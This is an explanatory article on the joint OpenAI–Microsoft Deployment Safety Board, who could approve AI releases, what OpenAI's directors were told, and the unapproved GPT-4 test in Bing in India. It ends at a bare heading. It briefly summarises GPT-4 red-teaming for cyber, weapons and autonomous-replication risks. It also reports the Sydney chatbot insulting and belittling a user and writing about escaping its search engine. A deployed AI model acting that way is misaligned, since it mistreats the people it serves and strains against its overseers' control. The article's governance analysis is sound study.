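# The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board and what OpenAI's directors knew about launches

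## Who could approve or stop a release at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

In 2021 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its funder Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review certain powerful AI models before release. Former OpenAI directors and employees have since said that some models reached users without the DSB's approval, and that OpenAI's board of directors learned of launches late or received false information about safety reviews. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Some of them later gave evidence about the releases in Musk v. Altman, a federal lawsuit tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

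Some accounts are hard to follow because witnesses and reporters use "the board" for both the DSB, which reviewed models, and the directors, who governed the whole organisation.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders came to think their research would need far more money than donors would give, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap. According to a January 2026 ruling in Musk v. Altman, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. The people who built and tested the models therefore worked for the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors had final authority over it.

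OpenAI's directors governed the nonprofit, which owned and controlled a managing entity called OpenAI GP LLC, which in turn controlled the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. When OpenAI announced the for-profit subsidiary, it promised that the company's main fiduciary obligation (a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) would be to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) likewise said that each director had to serve the mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the main beneficiary was humanity rather than the investors. Directors could therefore delay a profitable launch on safety grounds as part of their job, without having to justify it to shareholders as directors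 of an ordinary company would. This arrangement lasted until OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and $2 billion in March 2021, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion. In return it got licences and a share of profits. The 2019 agreement gave it the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, and the 2021 and 2023 amendments widened its rights. Microsoft could therefore build OpenAI's models into its own products. It also had the means to do so. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI did not distribute the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft.

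Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board of directors in 2022 or 2023, and the directors had no authority over Microsoft's staff. A model could reach the public through an OpenAI launch or a Microsoft product, but the directors governed only OpenAI.

### The directors

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the membership from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. Nine people were directors when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and six of them remained at the start of November 2023. "Independent" in the table means only that the director was not an OpenAI executive or employee.

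| Director | Role | November 2022 | Start of November 2023 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Executive (chief executive) | Yes | Yes | 17 November 2023; later returned |
| Greg Brockman | Executive (president; chairman of the directors) | Yes | Yes | 17 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Executive (chief scientist) | Yes | Yes | Late November 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent (chief executive of Quora) | Yes | Yes | Stayed |
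| Tasha McCauley | Independent (technology entrepreneur) | Yes | Yes | November 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Independent (Georgetown University researcher) | Yes | Yes | 30 November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | Independent (investor, LinkedIn founder) | Yes | No | January 2023, by his LinkedIn profile; reported in March |
| Shivon Zilis | Independent (worked for Elon Musk's companies) | Yes | No | 23 March 2023 |
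| Will Hurd | Independent (former congressman) | Yes | No | 13 July 2023 |

The 2022 column is partly inferred. Loeber had the 2021 tax return but not the 2022 one, and found no sign of a change during 2022. The 2023 return, as listed by ProPublica, supports this inference because it includes Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd as unpaid directors who served that year.

The test of independence is limited. Loeber thought D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because he was building Poe, a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI and partly competed with it. Zilis had children with Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. Such ties matter a good deal when directors vote on a contract, but they matter less for establishing who knew about a launch. For that, the relevant question is whether a director worked inside the company.

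Altman was a director and knew what OpenAI was releasing, so a claim that "the board was not told" can only be about the directors outside management. There were six of them when ChatGPT launched and three a year later. *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X* (Gupta, 2024) gives the six-member board of November 2023 as the board at the time of the launch, which leaves out Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. Anyone checking the claim also has to find out what those three knew.

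The departures also ended the independent directors' majority. Altman correctly testified to the Senate in May 2023 that most directors were independent, since four of the seven were. After Hurd left in July, three of six were. If each director had one vote, the independent directors could no longer pass a motion unless an executive joined them.

### The models

Four names recur in the accounts of what the directors knew.

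- GPT-3.5 was a family of language models that OpenAI offered to software developers during 2022.
- ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was a free chat service that at first ran on a GPT-3.5 model.
- GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was a new and markedly more capable model.
- GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, was a revised version of GPT-4.

According to Altman, OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI must therefore have had the model by mid-September 2022, and was already testing it when it launched ChatGPT on the older technology.

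Reports of the trial do not always distinguish between ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Musk v. Altman*, its account of the seventh day, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that Toner testified about "ChatGPT-4" and "ChatGPT-4 turbo". OpenAI released nothing under either name, and "ChatGPT-4" could mean the chat service of 2022 or the model of 2023.

### The path of a safety finding

In June 2023 Altman answered written questions from senators, one of whom had asked which tests a model must pass before release. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) called his answer a snapshot of a process that OpenAI kept changing, so it may not exactly match the process in November 2022. His answer, his testimony about GPT-4 and the later evidence of former directors together describe a release process with five steps.

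1. A tester finds a problem. For GPT-4 the testers included outside specialists who did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They looked for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. Outside testers could report what they found. They depended on OpenAI for access to the model and for any news of what became of their report.

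2. Safety staff judge how serious the problem is and work on a fix. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risk category that the model had to refuse. At other times staff relied on a broader judgement that they understood the risk well enough. They had the test results at first hand, but they worked under Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who by November 2023 led research, product and safety together, according to OpenAI (2023). A request for delay would thus go up to an executive who was also responsible for getting products out.

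3. A review body examines the model, if the model gets that far. Altman told the senators that a "safety board" gave heightened review to models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones. It could carry out further technical and social analysis or instruct employees to do so. Altman did not name the body, but the description fits the DSB. Models with technical features comparable to those already in use were "not routed" to it. The reviewers therefore depended on whoever sorted the models, and the answer leaves open who that was.

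4. The chief executive decides. Altman ran the company and could hold a model back or let it go. He relied on Murati and the staff below her for the state of the tests, and he was the main channel through which news of the company reached the directors.

5. The directors oversee the chief executive. They could dismiss him, and through the nonprofit they controlled the company. For information they depended largely on the person they were overseeing. McCauley made this point in a video deposition that Piedmont Exedra covered on the trial's eighth day: the structure needed the organisation's leadership to keep the directors informed, and by 2023 they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them.

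Altman described the sorting rule at step 3 as a test of the model's technical novelty. A new way of offering an existing model to the public might not meet that test, however many people used the product. GPT-4 plainly called for heightened review under this rule. It is much less clear whether ChatGPT did, because it was built on a kind of model that developers already had. One can argue either way about GPT-4 Turbo.

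Information could also reach the directors without going through the fourth step. Brockman and Sutskever were both executives and directors, and either could have told the others about a coming launch. Staff could also go to the directors themselves. Toner has said that two executives did so in October 2023, with screenshots and documents about Altman's conduct. But that was almost a year after ChatGPT's release, and she said the two had not felt comfortable speaking earlier. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". She and McCauley had both voted to dismiss Altman, and Musk's lawyers put their depositions before the jury, so neither is a neutral witness on how well he kept them informed. The evidence that the board depended on him for information is OpenAI's structure, not their testimony.

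### Approving a release, being told of it and asking about it

Arguments about these launches tend to confuse the right to approve a release, the right to be told about it, and the right to ask about it. Someone with a right to approve can stop a release by withholding consent, so management has to bring the decision to them. A right to be told is weaker. The release can go ahead without the holder's consent, but somebody has to notify them, and failing to do so is an identifiable breach. Someone with only a right to ask is owed an answer but not notice, so they have to know enough to ask the question.

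The DSB appears to have had the right to approve releases, at least for the models that came to it. Toner complained that one Microsoft release lacked the DSB's approval, which makes sense only if approval was required.

None of the five governance provisions Altman listed for the Senate gave the directors a vote on releasing a product. The provisions covered the nonprofit's control, the directors' duty to the mission, their independence and the limits on profit. Altman also testified that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, but nobody was describing ChatGPT or GPT-4 as AGI in that sense. The directors did vote on large contracts. Zilis voted for the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, and the directors considered a proposed energy purchase from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest.

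It is normal for directors to vote on contracts and leave launches to management. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers and do not manage the organisation themselves. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this testimony, if anything, helped Altman, because it means that launching ChatGPT without a directors' vote was not improper in itself.

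It is harder to settle whether the directors had a right to be told. In the remarks that Gupta quotes, Toner says that the directors were "not informed in advance" of ChatGPT, but she cites no rule that required notice. She argues that the nonprofit's directors were there to put the public good ahead of profit, and that they could not do that if Altman withheld information. Expecting directors to be told about launches can be reasonable but still hard to enforce, because people will disagree about which launches were important enough to mention.

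OpenAI's directors had the right to ask whether a product had been reviewed, but they could not ask about a product they had never heard of. A director who did ask, and got the answer from the chief executive, needed a second source to check it against, such as the DSB's own records or a member of the safety staff. According to Toner's testimony, Altman told the directors that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. To test that statement, they would have had to know how the DSB decided which releases needed review.

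Even without a vote, directors who knew of a launch beforehand could have questioned the safety staff or called a meeting. Since they controlled the company, they could presumably also have ordered a delay. If they found out afterwards, they could still dismiss the chief executive, but the public would already have the product.

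## How the Deployment Safety Board worked

Most of the public evidence about the DSB's procedure comes from two documents that Microsoft and OpenAI wrote for the British government. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the government asked several leading AI companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas. One of these, listed in the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), was responsible capability scaling, meaning how a company manages risk as its systems become more capable. Microsoft described the DSB under that heading, and OpenAI described it while introducing its own new safety policy.

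Archived copies of OpenAI's answer and of Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) are dated 26 October 2023, about three weeks before the directors dismissed Altman. The companies were therefore writing before the public dispute over who had reviewed what. But they were writing for a government considering how to regulate them, so they had a reason to make the process sound orderly. Both accounts are short summaries, and neither company appears to have published the DSB's rules.

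Microsoft (2023) says that the two companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021. They expected to need a thorough pre-release review focused on safety and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and wanted it in place before any regulation or outside commitment required one. If this account is right, the DSB began as a private arrangement, with no regulator checking whether the companies followed it.

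### From threshold to approval

The companies jointly defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a safety review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft does not define that phrase, but the phrase presumably covers building a model into another product, as Microsoft does with OpenAI models in its search engine, Bing.

OpenAI (2023) says the DSB dealt with deployment, not earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a certain size or capability. By the time the DSB saw a model, the companies had already paid to build it and probably had plans for using it.

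A model went to review only if somebody already believed it was capable enough. According to Microsoft, the review included "model capability discovery", which means finding out what the model can do. An early underestimate could therefore keep a model from the tests that would have corrected the estimate. Neither company says who made the initial judgement.

The sorting rule that Altman had described to the senators four months earlier was different because it compared a new model with those already in use. Unlike a fixed threshold, which catches every model above it, such a comparison can let through a revised version of a model already on sale. GPT-4 Turbo would presumably have been above any threshold that GPT-4 had crossed, but someone could have called it comparable to GPT-4. The later argument over whether it needed review arose from this ambiguity.

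Once a model had triggered a review, teams at the two companies prepared documents for the DSB to examine, which Microsoft calls "detailed artefacts". The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. The documents recorded how the companies had mapped, measured and managed the risks, terms that come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping means identifying risks and deciding which matter most, measuring means finding out how common a problem is and how well the safeguards work, and managing means reducing the risks.

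The documents covered adversarial testing and evaluation by third parties "as appropriate". That wording allows a review with no outside evaluation, and Microsoft does not say who decided what was appropriate.

The cybersecurity work on GPT-4 shows what such a record could contain. OpenAI hired outside specialists to test whether the model could help an attacker. They found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to process at once, but was poor at building working attacks. It also struggled with factual parts of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), such as listing targets, though it wrote realistic messages when given the right background on a target. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring.

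Other results would have made it harder for a reviewer to decide whether to approve a launch. Red-teamers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone make such a weapon, but that in some cases it cut the research time by several hours without loss of accuracy. The Alignment Research Center found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating autonomously, but anyone approving the finished model had to judge whether that result still held. OpenAI does not say which of these findings the DSB received, though they are the kind of evidence that Microsoft describes.

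OpenAI describes the outcome of a review most clearly, saying that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models" above the threshold. Microsoft mentions only review, not approval. If OpenAI's wording is accurate, each company made its own decision to deploy and then needed the DSB's agreement. Assuming both companies had people on the DSB, OpenAI's representatives had a say over Microsoft's products that OpenAI's own directors lacked, and Microsoft's representatives had a say over OpenAI's launches.

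### Which models went through it

Microsoft says the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4", while OpenAI calls GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". Both statements can be true if the DSB reviewed other models between GPT-4 and October 2023. OpenAI released at least two candidates around that time, GPT-4's vision features and the image generator DALL-E 3, but it does not say that the DSB reviewed either. Alternatively, the DSB may have reviewed earlier models that did not strictly require its approval, or one company may have worded its statement imprecisely.

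ChatGPT came out before GPT-4 and ran on an older model. If GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for DSB review, as OpenAI says, then OpenAI did not break the DSB's rules by launching ChatGPT without one. OpenAI made this classification afterwards and had an interest in it, but it fits what Altman told the senators about models comparable to those already in use. The complaint about ChatGPT is therefore better understood as being about whether the directors were told about the launch.

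It also means that the Deployment Safety Board, set up in 2021, was not required to review a release until GPT-4. The people running it had little or no practice in applying its written procedure, whatever that was, to a release that one of the companies was eager to make.

### Microsoft's separate product review

After the DSB's joint review of a model, Microsoft ran its own review of that model inside a particular product, where engineers could add further safeguards and measure their effect. A model that is acceptable in a coding assistant might cause trouble in a search engine that millions of people use for medical questions.

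Microsoft's example is Bing Chat, its search chatbot built on GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the underlying model. A mixed group of experts then attacked the chatbot over many rounds before a limited preview. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, to find harms that could occur without a malicious user. Microsoft developed ways to measure harmful content, answers that the chatbot's sources did not support, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. It partly automated these measurements so that staff could repeat them whenever the product changed.

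To reduce the problems it found, the Bing team filtered outputs, gave the model standing instructions, linked answers to websites and limited the number of exchanges in a session. It also released the chatbot in stages. Microsoft's account of this work does not mention a DSB decision, even though Bing Chat ran on the one model that both companies say the DSB reviewed.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, chaired the company's Responsible AI Council, which brought executives and technical teams together to discuss difficult cases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says that senior experts reviewed each team's tests and safeguards before launch and could impose further requirements.

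Microsoft says it formalised its requirements for generative AI during 2023, and in October of that year it was still introducing consistent red-teaming of high-risk products by people outside the product team. Tests from 2022 or early 2023 may therefore predate parts of this procedure.

Microsoft has published more about its internal reviews than either company has about the DSB. Its Sensitive Uses programme, which examines applications that could seriously affect people's safety, rights or opportunities, had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. There is no comparable count for the DSB.

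Microsoft's product review could catch a dangerous chatbot that the DSB had missed, but it could not replace OpenAI's part in a joint decision, because Microsoft was reviewing a product it wanted to launch.

### Members, votes and records

The companies' accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to check whether the DSB did its job. The details this table lists as missing do not appear to be public.

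| Matter | What the companies have disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | They defined them jointly | The capabilities, the tests and the scores that counted |
| Members | The body was joint | Names, numbers, seniority and each company's share of seats |
| Voting | The DSB approved deployments, according to OpenAI | Whether approval had to be unanimous, and what happened in a tie |
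| Vetoes and refusals | A need for approval implies a power to refuse | Any case of refusal or delay, or a statement that there was none |
| Records | Teams prepared documents for each review | The documents themselves, minutes and a list of decisions |
| Notice | Review came before deployment | Who had to submit a model, and how far ahead |
| Reporting | Nothing | Any duty to report to the directors of OpenAI or Microsoft |
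| Breaches | Nothing | Any penalty, or a procedure for stopping an unapproved release |

The published procedure gives neither company's directors a role and does not require anyone to report to them. The DSB could have examined GPT-4 carefully, approved it and recorded its reasons without OpenAI's independent directors hearing about it. They might not have heard about an unapproved release either, unless an executive or employee chose to tell them.

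Some of this secrecy is understandable, since a published list of dangerous capabilities and test scores might help people misuse a model, and companies rarely release minutes of internal meetings. Those reasons hardly apply to the number of members, the voting rule or the number of refusals.

### A small test in one country

Suppose Microsoft builds a chatbot on GPT-4 and offers it to 1 percent of its search users in one country, before either company has released GPT-4 anywhere. GPT-4 is above the threshold, since OpenAI calls it eligible, but it is unclear whether such a small test counts as a release or a deployment.

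A small release arguably does not require the DSB's approval. Companies have to show unfinished models to some outsiders to test them, and the Alignment Research Center and the red-teamers used GPT-4 before its public release. If every such use required approval, the DSB would have had to approve a model before outside testers could collect the evidence for approving it. Microsoft also says that releasing a product to a limited number of users helps it find and measure risks, so a small release could be considered part of the testing.

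Hired testers know that they are handling an unfinished system and are there to report what goes wrong, while search users want answers and may act on them. In its 2024 report, Microsoft places the "controlled release to a limited number of users" in the stage where a team releases and operates its product, after the reviews. It says red-teaming for Bing Chat came before the limited preview. Altman likewise told the Senate that OpenAI deployed models by releasing them to "gradually larger groups of people", so by his description even a release to the smallest group is a deployment.

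The published trigger for DSB approval has no minimum number of users and no exception for releases limited to one country. Putting OpenAI's model into a Microsoft search product for the public would look like downstream deployment even if the test was not a "first release". The test therefore probably needed the DSB's approval beforehand, although an unpublished definition could change this.

The companies had reason to settle this point when they designed the process. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using earlier models, so such trials were familiar by the time the DSB was created. The point later became an issue with GPT-4 in Bing in India, a deployment that TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the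 red flags behind Altman's dismissal.

The published procedure does not assign anyone the job of notifying the DSB. Microsoft is the natural candidate in this example because it decides whether to deploy. OpenAI's staff should also have known about the test if both companies' teams were preparing the documents. But Microsoft could possess the model's weights, according to Altman, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without OpenAI's involvement. The DSB might therefore depend entirely on Microsoft's product team, or its manager, to learn that the test was coming.

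If nobody told the DSB about the test, it would begin without the board's approval. Microsoft's own reviewers might still find a fault and stop the test if the product team had gone to them. Once OpenAI's staff found out, they could ask Microsoft to suspend the test until the DSB had met, and take the matter to Altman if Microsoft refused. Whether OpenAI could force a suspension would depend on whether its contracts with Microsoft made the DSB's approval binding.

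OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft's staff, so they would have had to tell Altman to press Microsoft. A late review could still lead to better safeguards or end the test.

### After October 2023

The last confirmed date on which both companies described the DSB as a working body is 26 October 2023. OpenAI wrote that day that the DSB's role might change as the company learned more about risks, and that lessons from the GPT-4 review would shape its new Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI released the first version of that framework on 18 December (OpenAI, 2023).

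The DSB may have held at least one review after GPT-4's. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from the DSB. Murati made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, according to Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. That would probably be the latest review on record, but Tokenfeed is a summary site retelling Murati's deposition, which is weak evidence that the DSB met.

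Later documents suggest that each company reviewed models separately. A passage on working with OpenAI in Microsoft's May 2024 report lists three foundations for safe deployment: OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The passage does not mention the DSB, which Microsoft had presented seven months earlier as the companies' joint check on powerful models. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's own pre-deployment oversight as covering every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

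OpenAI also changed how it described its release decisions. In a later safety update, it said that staff on its Safety Advisory Group make recommendations, company leaders decide, and the directors oversee those decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the same arrangement and names the committee of directors responsible for oversight. OpenAI describes no role for Microsoft in this process.

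Microsoft now has its own capability thresholds for weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They are set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which also has sections on deployment decisions and reporting channels. In the executive summary of *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and does not mention the DSB.

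These documents don't show whether the companies closed the DSB in 2024 or kept it running without publicizing it. Neither company appears to have announced its end, a successor or a final meeting. If it did end, OpenAI's staff lost the only known procedure that let them withhold approval from a Microsoft product built on their model.

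## GPT-4 in Bing in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot on users of its Bing search engine in India. The company later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said he was told that the DSB had not approved the test. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey has reported that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

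### Sydney before the launch

Microsoft code-named the chatbot Sydney. In February 2023, Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston described Sydney as "a chat feature based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020 (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Microsoft told Digital Trends only that the tests had begun "more than a year ago".

These statements date the start of Sydney but don't identify which models Microsoft added later. GPT-4 did not exist in 2020. Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next-generation GPT model in the summer of 2022, and that seeing it inspired the company to explore using it in Bing. A trial of GPT-4 in India therefore cannot have begun before that summer, whatever Microsoft had been running there since 2020. Roulston's statement can be accurate and still omit the part of the test that people later argued about.

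On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "Sidney" had become rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, its reply included "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When the user threatened to share screenshots, it said the user was "either delusional or paranoid".

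Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the user had grown aggressive too, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. That makes the exchange less typical of ordinary searching, but a company launching a public chatbot has to expect that some users will be rude to it.

Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. There is good reason to believe they were, because the user posted them almost three months before Sydney's behaviour became news, so nobody could have copied them from the coverage. The replies are weaker evidence that the model was GPT-4. They closely resemble what the GPT-4 version of Bing produced in February, but Microsoft's own instructions or training could have given two different models a similar manner.

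Microsoft apparently did little with the complaint. Semafor reported that the customer service representative who answered on the forum asked whether it was about a Bing issue. Another user wrote that the bot should be removed or "fixed completely". In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

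A warning from the India test had to pass through Microsoft before the DSB or OpenAI's directors could consider it. At least one warning got no further than a support forum. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, found the forum thread in February and drew attention to it. Schmidt thought Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia, and The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* places the November tests in both countries. The allegations about the DSB concern only India.

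### The February 2023 launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Within days, some of them were getting strange and hostile replies. In the best-known exchange, with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him, and wrote about escaping the search engine.

Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president responsible for search, said that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 messages a day, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. It soon began to relax the limits.

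Microsoft executives defended testing on the public. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes what Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios: "You have to get it out and test it with people."

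A small public trial is a sensible way to find problems before a large launch, because paid testers cannot easily reproduce everything that millions of people will type. But it only improves safety if the people who decide on the next release see the results. By this reasoning, the India test should have prevented the trouble in February. It had already produced a complaint about hostile replies in a quarrelsome conversation. If someone had read the complaint and taken it seriously, Microsoft could have limited the length of conversations before launch.

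Microsoft did not say at first which model the new Bing used. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Mehdi announced that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of the model. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4* notes that people had largely assumed this without confirmation.

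According to the Lokmat Times, The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against integrating an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing too soon, saying it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* gives the same account and says that Microsoft seems to have ignored the advice. Microsoft may instead have considered the advice and decided that the risk was acceptable.

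OpenAI and Microsoft were also commercial rivals. According to the same Journal report, some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, while others argued that Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. When OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down, it was therefore also advising a competitor, though events in February supported the advice.

The reported warning was about putting GPT-4 into Bing, and these accounts don't link it to the India test in particular. It is still useful evidence about the DSB. If Microsoft needed the DSB's approval to deploy GPT-4, OpenAI's representatives could have withheld it until the strange responses were under control. Instead, OpenAI gave advice but did not block the launch, and Microsoft went ahead. Perhaps the people who gave the warning had no say in the DSB's decision, or perhaps OpenAI's representatives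 shared the concern but did not think it serious enough to block their largest investor's product.

### What Kokotajlo saw and what he was told

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. That June he helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more transparency and better whistleblower protection. Roose interviewed him for The New York Times, and The New Zealand Herald reprinted the report.

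Kokotajlo's general complaint was that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the India test as an example. His account mixes what he observed at OpenAI with what he heard from others, and some parts are better supported than others.

| Part of the account | Kokotajlo's basis for it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety procedures rarely slowed releases | His own observation as an employee | No refusal by the DSB is publicly known |
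| The India test used an unreleased GPT-4 | Some OpenAI employees believed so | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| Microsoft did not have the DSB's approval | Someone told him | Hagey reported the same |
| The DSB learned of the test through reports of strange behaviour | Apparently someone told him | Users did complain, but it is unclear whether the DSB saw those complaints |
| The DSB did nothing to stop a wider rollout | Apparently someone told him | The rollout went ahead, and Microsoft says a review body had approved it |

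Kokotajlo did not claim to have attended a DSB meeting or seen the DSB's records. The person who told him about the missing approval is unnamed, so outsiders cannot judge how much that person knew. Kokotajlo's governance work may have put him close to people who did know, but his forecasting work would not in itself have given him access to deployment decisions.

He also had strong views. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent, and he was campaigning for regulation. But he had refused to sign OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement when he left, and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity so that he could speak freely. That is a reason to think he was sincere, though he could still have passed on a mistaken report.

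Kokotajlo's statement that "the board" learned of the tests and did nothing to stop Microsoft is the easiest part of the story to misread. He was talking about the DSB, because the sentence begins with the lack of approval from "the safety board" and the later "board" refers back to it. If he had meant OpenAI's directors, he would have been alleging that they knew about the test before Bing's wider rollout and let it continue, which would contradict Hagey's reporting that Altman had kept the matter from them.

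It is also unclear when the DSB is supposed to have found out. The "series of reports" about Bing's behaviour could mean the complaints from India in November or the news coverage of February 2023. The DSB looks considerably worse if it found out in November, because it then had more than two months to act before the launch. If it found out about India in February, the new Bing was already in its limited preview, and the DSB could only have stopped the expansion to more users.

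Even if the DSB did nothing to stop the rollout, it might have learned of the unapproved test, reviewed GPT-4 and then allowed the February launch. That would fit both Kokotajlo's complaint and the two companies' statements that the DSB reviewed GPT-4, but users in India would still have used a model that nobody had approved for them.

### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed Kokotajlo's account in the same New York Times report. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

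Shaw's defence was that the India test did not involve OpenAI's technology, which would have meant that it did not need the DSB's approval. He did not say that the DSB had approved it. Microsoft later contradicted his defence by confirming that the test had used GPT-4.

The confirmation also casts doubt on Shaw's statement about the first release. If people in India were using GPT-4 through Bing in 2022, the statement is true only if a limited public test does not count as a release. Even then, Microsoft may still have needed approval, because the DSB's published triggers covered "downstream deployment" as well as first release.

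The denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft had been telling reporters since February 2023 that Sydney began on earlier models, and someone who checked only how the project started could have concluded that OpenAI was not involved. But Shaw was answering a specific allegation, about a year and a half after the test. If the DSB had recorded an approval or an exemption for India, Microsoft should have been able to find out which model was involved before denying the allegation. The mistake suggests that no such record existed, or that nobody looked for it.

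Shaw's phrase "a predecessor to the safety board" is harder to explain. In its October 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021, said the companies had used them for GPT-4, and did not mention an earlier body. Perhaps the group that reviewed GPT-4 had another name or a less formal structure, and the companies later treated it and the DSB as the same institution.

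If so, Microsoft would have a weak argument that nobody could have broken the DSB's rules, because the DSB did not yet exist in its later form when the India test began. By Microsoft's own account, the process was in place from 2021, and renaming the reviewing body would not remove the obligation to consult it. The argument would be stronger if the approval requirement had started only in early 2023, but neither company has said that it did.

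Microsoft's use of GPT-4 does not prove that approval was missing. The evidence that it was missing comes mainly from people connected with OpenAI: Kokotajlo's unnamed informant, the insiders behind Hagey's reporting, and Toner, who complained about a Microsoft release. Their accounts may not be fully independent, since they could all have heard the story from the same few employees. Still, no record of an approval appears to be public, and producing one would have been the simplest way to answer the allegation.

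### What the directors learned

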